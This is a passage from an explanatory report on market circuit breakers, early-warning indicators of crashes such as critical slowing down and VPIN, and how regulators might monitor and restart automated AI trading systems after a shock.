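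| Introduced | Falls that stopped trading | First serious test |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | About 12% and 19% | None |
| Early 1997 | About 5.4% and 8.5% | Two halts on 27 October 1997 |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Not reached in the 2010 flash crash |
| After 2010 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Four halts in March 2020 |

The early triggers for halting trading were fixed point drops in the Dow Jones index, so they became smaller in percentage terms as the market rose. By October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% was enough to reach the first trigger. Trading stopped for half an hour. Prices fell again as soon as it resumed, and 24 minutes later the second trigger closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that the triggers had been too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early close might have added to the selling.

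China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. The breaker closed the market on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January within half an hour of the opening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that the regulator suspended it that evening, saying that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

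The triggers were clearly too low for such a volatile market. They would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016). Besides the breaker, investors had another reason to sell that week, because a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was due to expire.

South Korea has halted trading far more often in 2026. When its main index, the KOSPI, falls by 8% or 15%, trading stops for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The KOSPI had triggered at least eight halts by 29 July (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). By mid-July, more than half of all KOSPI halts on record had occurred in 2026 (Financial News, 2026). *How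 Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes another on 15 October.

Korea also has a milder safeguard for automated trading, the "sidecar", which blocks program trading in one direction for five minutes while individual investors can keep trading. Lee (2026) counted 43 sidecars on the KOSPI by 30 July, and wrote that share prices had often kept falling until the full circuit breaker halted trading. But there were only about eight full halts, so most sidecars did not lead to one. This doesn't show that sidecars prevented halts, because some may have blocked buying, and others may have come on days when selling would have faded anyway. A five-minute pause also doesn't resolve the worries about AI spending, oil prices and interest rates that drove much of the selling.

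*Critical Market Crashes* reports that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers (trading halts) in the 1987 crash and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence that such halts don't protect markets, since countries with nervous markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A circuit breaker could create the kind of feedback it is meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know that a trading halt will stop them from selling their shares. As the price nears the trigger, some sell early. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings it closer to the trigger and gives others a reason to sell. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

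The model fits some real data. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, volatility and trading volume in US share-index futures from 2013 to 2020 rose as the market neared a circuit breaker's trigger, and volatility rose faster the closer the market got. However, a market near its trigger has also just fallen sharply, which tends to increase volatility with or without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

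China's brief experiment with circuit breakers provides more direct evidence. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analysed more than 30 million trading observations and found that prices tended to keep falling as the market approached the levels that would halt trading. This "magnet effect" was stronger for the all-day closure than for the 15-minute halt. Other researchers have used data from the same episode to dispute the effect.

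Studies of the US trading halts of March 2020 also disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center found that the market fell faster as it neared the trigger. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges instead reports that traders held back just before the halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also found no magnet effect, arguing that the index kept falling after trading resumed and settled at levels unrelated to the triggers.

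Exchanges and trading firms had a stake in the last two findings, and four halts are a small sample. One halt came a second after the market opened, too soon for traders to rush to sell before it. The working group's argument is also incomplete, because prices could keep falling after a halt even if fear of the halt had led some traders to sell earlier.

Short pauses seem safer. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices neared the trigger and that falling prices began to recover. This is compatible with the Chinese result, because missing a few minutes of trading harms an investor much less than missing the rest of the day. Circuit breakers therefore seem least likely to cause a rush when the halts are short and the triggers are far outside normal daily moves.

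Even if traders don't rush to trade before a halt, the halt may not help. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that the March 2020 halts made share prices more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after the market reopened, but also increased purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet-effect model, told MIT Sloan that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction before those halts and would probably have been fine without them.

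### Human review and deliberate delay

When the stock exchanges automatically halted trading in March 2020, staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the related futures by hand. Conditions favored a quick response, because the staff were already on a conference call when the trigger came and knew exactly what to do. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, they were still about a minute late each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

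In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a person who needs a minute to press the button prevents very little of the price fall that follows the fake headline. Steady selling by 400 agents pushes the price towards a level about $5.83 below the share's true value, even without a fall in the market's depth, which would make the drop worse. Each second, the price covers about 3% of the remaining distance, so it is down by $1.60 after ten seconds and by about $5 after a minute.

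Checking individual orders would be slower still. The 400 agents send about 93 orders a minute after the headline. If each order took two minutes to check, the market would need nearly 190 reviewers on duty at once. Most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. These numbers support Breeden's doubts about having people check every action.

Human reviewers can do more when the system gives them time. If software spreads a sale over five days, a reviewer who finds a mistake on the first evening can still stop four fifths of the sale. Reviewers can also look at totals instead of single orders, and ask why thousands of accounts are selling the same share. But time is not enough if they simply approve what the software proposes. In the face-judging experiment, people deferred to the AI in about a third of their disagreements with it. Reviewers also need to keep their own skills, which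 is one argument for compulsory practice without AI. And they need the authority to change a faulty rule. The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt could cancel individual debts but had no power to end the scheme.

Slowing everything down equally can be dangerous. In the simulated market, buyers correct a low price at a rate of 3.2% a second. By the earlier formula for delayed corrections, the correction becomes unstable if the delay exceeds 1.57/0.032, or about 49 seconds. Making every order wait one minute would therefore cause wider and wider price swings, unless buyers allowed for pending orders. Delaying only large automated sales avoids this problem because buyers can still act at once. Nobody has tested such a rule with AI agents, and traders might find ways to disguise their sales.

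### Restarting after a halt

A halt is useful only if the system can restart safely. In March 2020, every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending, and the fourth restart was the fastest. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group attributed its speed partly to practice, although prices had also fallen more gradually before that halt. US exchanges rehearse the procedure four times a year. After the 2020 halts, the futures exchange arranged to reopen five minutes before the stock market, so that futures prices could guide the first share trades.

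After a restart, an AI agent's memory may still contain the false information that misled it. Wang and Saxena recommend saving the agent's memory after a shock, replaying the day with verified data and letting it trade more cautiously at first. They also recommend that emergency controls use different thresholds for stopping and restarting agents (hysteresis), so that agents don't keep switching on and off around a single threshold. For example, if a 3% fall in price stops the agents, they might restart only when the price is within 1% of normal. Their simulation didn't test either recommendation.

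Breeden raised the possibility of more extensive safeguards for banks, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. One bank might take over another's basic services during a failure, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. Important firms might also have to keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. The same preparations could help after AI agents fail, provided the backup doesn't depend on the same AI supplier as the system it replaces.

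## Early-warning indicators and their limits

A trading halt starts only after prices have begun to fall. An earlier indicator of weakening stability would give people more time to prepare. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances before a tipping point.

### Measuring recovery from ordinary fluctuations

Suppose that a system's own corrections pull a quantity x back towards zero at a rate λ, while random shocks of strength σ keep disturbing it. In symbols,

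dx = −λx dt + σ dW,

where dW represents the shocks. Per unit of time, the shocks add σ² to the variance of x. The corrections shrink x at the rate λ, so they shrink its square, and with it the variance, at the rate 2λ. The variance stops changing when these two effects cancel out, which gives

variance = σ²/(2λ).

In the time Δt between two readings, the corrections shrink any deviation to exp(−λΔt) of its size. The new shocks have nothing to do with the old deviation, so

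correlation between successive readings = exp(−λΔt).

If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 and Δt is 1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. In a loop like the lender's, where each round carries over a fraction g of the last deviation, the correlation equals g, the loop gain. An analyst could therefore estimate the gain from ordinary fluctuations without knowing what causes the feedback.

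Most of the change in λ comes late, because near a fold λ is proportional to the square root of the distance left to the threshold (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026, *From trends to optimized forecasts*). The table applies this rule to a system that starts with λ = 1.

| Distance left to the threshold | Recovery rate (λ) | Variance compared with the start | Correlation between readings |
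|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |

Halfway to the threshold, the correlation has risen only from 0.37 to 0.49. An estimate from 100 readings has a standard error of about 0.09, so the rise could easily be chance. The method also works only if conditions change slowly and in a steady direction, and the shocks are small. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets these requirements.

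### Stock markets before past crashes

If shocks get stronger while recovery stays equally fast, the variance rises but the correlation doesn't change, because the formula for the correlation doesn't include the strength of the shocks, σ.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined five US and European share indices before major crashes. The Dow Jones analysis covered the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. The researchers removed long-term trends from about four years of daily prices, ending at the market's peak, at least a month before each crash. The variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but the correlation between successive days showed little or no trend. The other four indices showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that growing shocks had probably caused the crashes while the markets were still far from a tipping point.

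Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found even less evidence of early warning. They tested six financial series before four crises, including the Asian crisis of 1997, using both 200 and 500 trading days of data. A simple trend test gave highly significant results almost everywhere, often in the wrong direction, but it was misleading because it compared overlapping periods. When a 100-day window moves forward by one day, 99 of the readings stay the same, so the indicator drifts smoothly and seems to have a trend even when nothing underlying has changed.

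After correcting for the overlap, Diks and colleagues found a significant rise in correlation only before the 1987 crash, and it disappeared when they used 500 days of data. About two of their 36 tests (six series, three indicators and two lengths of data) should have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Two did pass, the 1987 result and one that they traced to a statistical artefact.

These results mean that critical slowing down is not a reliable warning of a crash, but they don't rule out tipping points in financial markets. Diks and colleagues point out that share prices behave much like a random walk, in which the correlation between successive prices is always close to 1, so any further slowing would be hard to detect.

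### False alarms and shocks without warning

Rising variance was a better warning sign of the Dow's crashes than rising correlation, but variance also rose at other times. In 115 years of data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 strong rises in variance. They matched nine to financial crises and counted seven as false alarms.

Some of the matches are generous. One episode ended in May 1927, more than two years before the 1929 crash, and another preceded a 1983 crisis in Israel. Counting those two as false alarms would raise the total from seven to nine. A third episode began in December 1995, so anyone who sold shares then would have been out of the market for over four years before the dot-com crash.

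Researchers who study only past crashes can't see how often an indicator gives false alarms. Suppose that crashes occur in 4 years out of 100, and that an indicator rises before all 4 but also in 10 of the other 96 years. A study of the 4 crashes would find a perfect record, but a crash follows a rise in the indicator only 4 times in 14, or 29% of the time. Du Plessis and colleagues call it the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude from the perfect record that a crash is likely whenever the indicator rises. In court, the same error is to assume that because the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent, the defendant is unlikely to be innocent.

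Better statistics can remove some false alarms. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that gradually growing noise can produce a nearly perfect upward trend in variance with no tipping point ahead. Masuda's method therefore fits the variance with both a straight line and a curve that climbs towards infinity at some future threshold, and raises an alarm only when the curve fits much better three times in a row.

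In 100 simulations of a system with a fold, the method always raised an alarm before the threshold. When the alarm came very early, however, the method predicted a threshold well below the true one. It also used up to 50 variance estimates per run, each from 100 readings. At one reading per trading day, collecting that much data would take about 20 years.

Early-warning indicators give no warning, however much data is available, when a sudden shock tips a system that was recovering normally. The overloaded server in the earlier example was healthy until about ten seconds of extra traffic pushed it past its tipping point. A fake headline that reaches hundreds of trading agents at once is the same kind of shock. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* explains that the usual indicators also fail when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, because they rely on the system staying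 close to its resting state.

### The dispute over order-flow toxicity

Traders can also look for warnings in who is buying and selling. Market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell, lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. Traders call the orders that cause these losses "toxic". If market makers expect such losses, they may withdraw and leave the market without buyers.

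VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, is an attempt to measure this toxicity. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume and estimates how one-sided each bucket was. For example, if buyers initiated the trades for 28,000 of the 40,000 contracts in a bucket and sellers initiated the rest, the imbalance is 16,000/40,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets.

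Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, reported that VPIN had captured rising toxicity in the hours and days before the 2010 crash. In a 2011 article, they added that VPIN had reached its highest level to date by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began.

Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated the measure in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011) and disagreed. VPIN was high just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 of the earlier days since January 2008, or about 4%. It reached its record high only after the crash.

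They also found that VPIN rises when trading gets busier, even if buying and selling are no less balanced. The original method labelled all the trades in a given minute as purchases if the price had risen and as sales if it had fallen. Suppose each minute's label is a coin toss. If a bucket takes ten equally busy minutes to fill, some of the labels cancel out and the average imbalance is about 0.25. If heavier trading fills the bucket in one minute, every trade gets the same label and the imbalance is 1.

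Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and an analysis they had never performed. They also argued that isolated high readings on earlier days were irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, answered that VPIN had held only about its 95th percentile for that hour, and had matched or exceeded that on 39 earlier days.

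VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so even a reading in the top 1% occurs once every two days on average. High readings cluster on the same days, so a newer version of VPIN exceeded its 99th percentile on only about 3% of days, or about eight days a year. VPIN's inventors had suggested halting trading when it passed its 90th percentile, which the newer version did on 16% of days.

The critics of VPIN have the stronger case. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2015) used more accurate records of who had started each trade and found that VPIN predicted volatility only because rising volatility made it misclassify trades. A new indicator is useful only if it adds to what traders can already see. Half an hour before the 2010 crash, the VIX, a standard measure of expected volatility, was close to its 99th percentile relative to its average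 over the previous month, while the newer VPIN was at about its 80th. One crash is not enough to show that the VIX is a reliable warning.

### Kohli's fragility index

Instead of trying to predict when a crash will happen, Kohli tries to measure how much damage automated selling could do. The fragility index is

FI = 10,000 × Yσ√s/(1 − κ).

Here σ is the daily volatility of the share index, and Y is the strength of price impact, which brokers estimate from their own trades. The variable s measures how much the AI advisers' combined net trading varies from day to day, as a fraction of normal market volume. The formula uses a square root because price impact grows more slowly as orders get larger. The loop gain, κ, is an estimate of how far the advisers' trades move the index, multiplied by an estimate of how much the advisers trade in response to the previous day's move. The factor of 10,000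 converts the result into hundredths of a percentage point.

In an invented example, Y is 1, daily volatility is 1.2% and s is 4%. The numerator is 24. The index is 25.5 with a loop gain of 0.06 and 48 with a gain of 0.5.

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, such as the number of AI providers and the share of clients with automatic selling rules. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each five-year run and used it to forecast the tail loss in the second half. The forecast was fitted on 160 economies and checked on the other 80. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in tail losses that each forecast explained. A forecast with an R² of zero is no better than guessing the average.

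| Measure from the first half | R² in the 80 test economies |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
| Day-to-day variation in the advisers' trading | 0.35 |
| Share of the market with AI advisers | 0.23 |
| Correlation between the advisers' opinions | 0.12 |
| Correlation between clients' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration among AI providers | −0.01 |

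The index clearly beat the simpler measures, but its forecasts were still rough, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points when the typical tail loss was 0.87%. Concentration among providers was useless for forecasting, as Kohli's other results would suggest.

Leaving out the loop gain did not lower the score because the gain was small in these economies, so dividing by 1 − κ barely changed the index. The test supports a measure of how large the advisers' synchronised trades are and how easily they move prices. It doesn't show whether the index could detect a gain approaching 1, where feedback would matter most.

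In one simulated economy, a regulator watching ordinary volatility would have missed almost all of the risk from AI advisers. Annual volatility was 19.5% without the advisers and 19.7% when their clients owned 15% of the market. The damage was concentrated in rare bad weeks, which hardly affect a ten-year average.

Kohli has not tested the index on a real market because the necessary trading data don't yet exist. The formula is also based on an assumption about price impact that is built into the simulated economies, which gives the index an advantage it might not have in a real market. Kohli recommends recalibrating the index once real data become available.

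### What regulators could measure for AI systems

Adoption is the obvious first indicator. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK firms on their use of AI, and commercial surveys cover individual investors. Kohli cites one from March 2026 in which 62% of 938 US investors used AI tools for investment decisions. But a count of users doesn't measure how much money the software controls or what would make it sell. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a company's accounts adds nothing to the loop gain, while a fund with an automatic selling rule might add a lot.

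Commercial firms also track which AI providers people use. In data from late 2025 that Kohli cites, three providers received 88% of companies' spending on access to AI models. This probably understates how much companies rely on the same models, since different products can run on the same one. Provider shares are still a good guide to how far a fault in one model would spread, so a bank supervisor could use them to decide which outages to rehearse.

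The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published a report on monitoring AI adoption in October 2025. It set out possible indicators, looked closely at dependence on a few AI suppliers, and found that most national authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data. The board's work covers adoption and supplier dependence better than how AI systems would behave together in a crisis.

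Regulators need to test the systems under stress. In Wang and Saxena's tests, for example, Luna's calm record did not indicate how it would react to the fake headline. The best test would give many firms' systems the same new scenario and add up what they would buy and sell. Asking the systems for their opinions is not enough, because in Kohli's test economies, more similar opinions were associated with slightly smaller losses. Academics run tests of this kind on general-purpose models, and the Bank of England has said it will test for herding, but no one runs regular, published tests of the systems that financial firms use.

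An override rate is the share of automated decisions that people reverse. A low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that staff have stopped checking. Firms could find out which by planting known errors among the decisions that staff review. If reviewers reverse 2% of ordinary decisions but catch only 10 of 50 planted errors, the low rate suggests that they are missing real errors too.

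Time to correction measures the delay in the balancing loop. It is most useful when firms separately record how long they took to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. AWS's account of its 2025 outage provides such a timeline, but companies usually publish one only after a failure that customers noticed.

The most valuable missing data is on near misses, such as large automated sales that markets absorbed, overloads that cleared by themselves and wrong decisions that someone stopped in time. Firms have little reason to report these voluntarily, since the firm that reported most honestly would look the most dangerous. Individual companies may record override rates and near misses, but there seem to be no public figures for a whole industry.

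AI systems change too quickly to provide the decades of data that older methods require. Comparing many firms at a single moment could help. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, studied this approach in simulated networks. The raw spread between units in a network was an unreliable warning sign and sometimes shrank as a tipping point approached, because the units differed even in normal times.

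The signal became much more reliable when Bandara and colleagues first subtracted each unit's normal level, and it still worked when they could observe only 20% of the units. They tested the method on simulated species, epidemics and genes, so it may not transfer to AI systems or banks. Regulators who want to try it need to record normal levels before trouble starts.

### Whether a warning leaves time to act

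A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to decide and act. Kohli's index uses years of data, so it could inform a decision about which selling rules to allow but couldn't help stop a crash in progress. After the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's market, the agents did most of their selling within four minutes, so only an automatic control could have responded to a signal in time.

Du Plessis and colleagues also argue that a warning should come with a deadline. People can check how often forecasts of a crash within three months come true, but they can never disprove a forecast without a deadline.

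An indicator can be useful despite frequent false alarms. In the example with 14 warnings and 4 crashes, suppose that responding to a warning costs $1 billion and, when a crash is coming, has a 50% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. The expected benefit of responding is 4/14 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or about $1.4 billion, so responding is worthwhile at $1 billion but wouldn't be at $2 billion.

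In Kohli's simulations, the combined changes to how the software sells had no measurable cost to clients. If that held in real markets, regulators could adopt the changes now, without waiting for a warning from the fragility index.

Diks and colleagues note that investors who learn of a coming crisis may sell at once, causing it or bringing it forward. Keeping the warning secret would avoid this, but then banks and investors couldn't prepare.

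Responding successfully to warnings makes the indicator look less accurate. Suppose a regulator acts on ten warnings, four of which would have led to crashes, and prevents three of those crashes. The record then contains one crash after ten warnings, and critics could reasonably ask why the regulator keeps intervening. The hospital model that seemed to overestimate risk because doctors had acted on its warnings has the same problem.

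Responding to a warning can also distort the indicator. If a regulator caps the AI advisers' combined trading, their trades vary less and the fragility index falls, even though every client's software still follows the same selling rules. Lifting the cap because the index had fallen would bring back the original risk.
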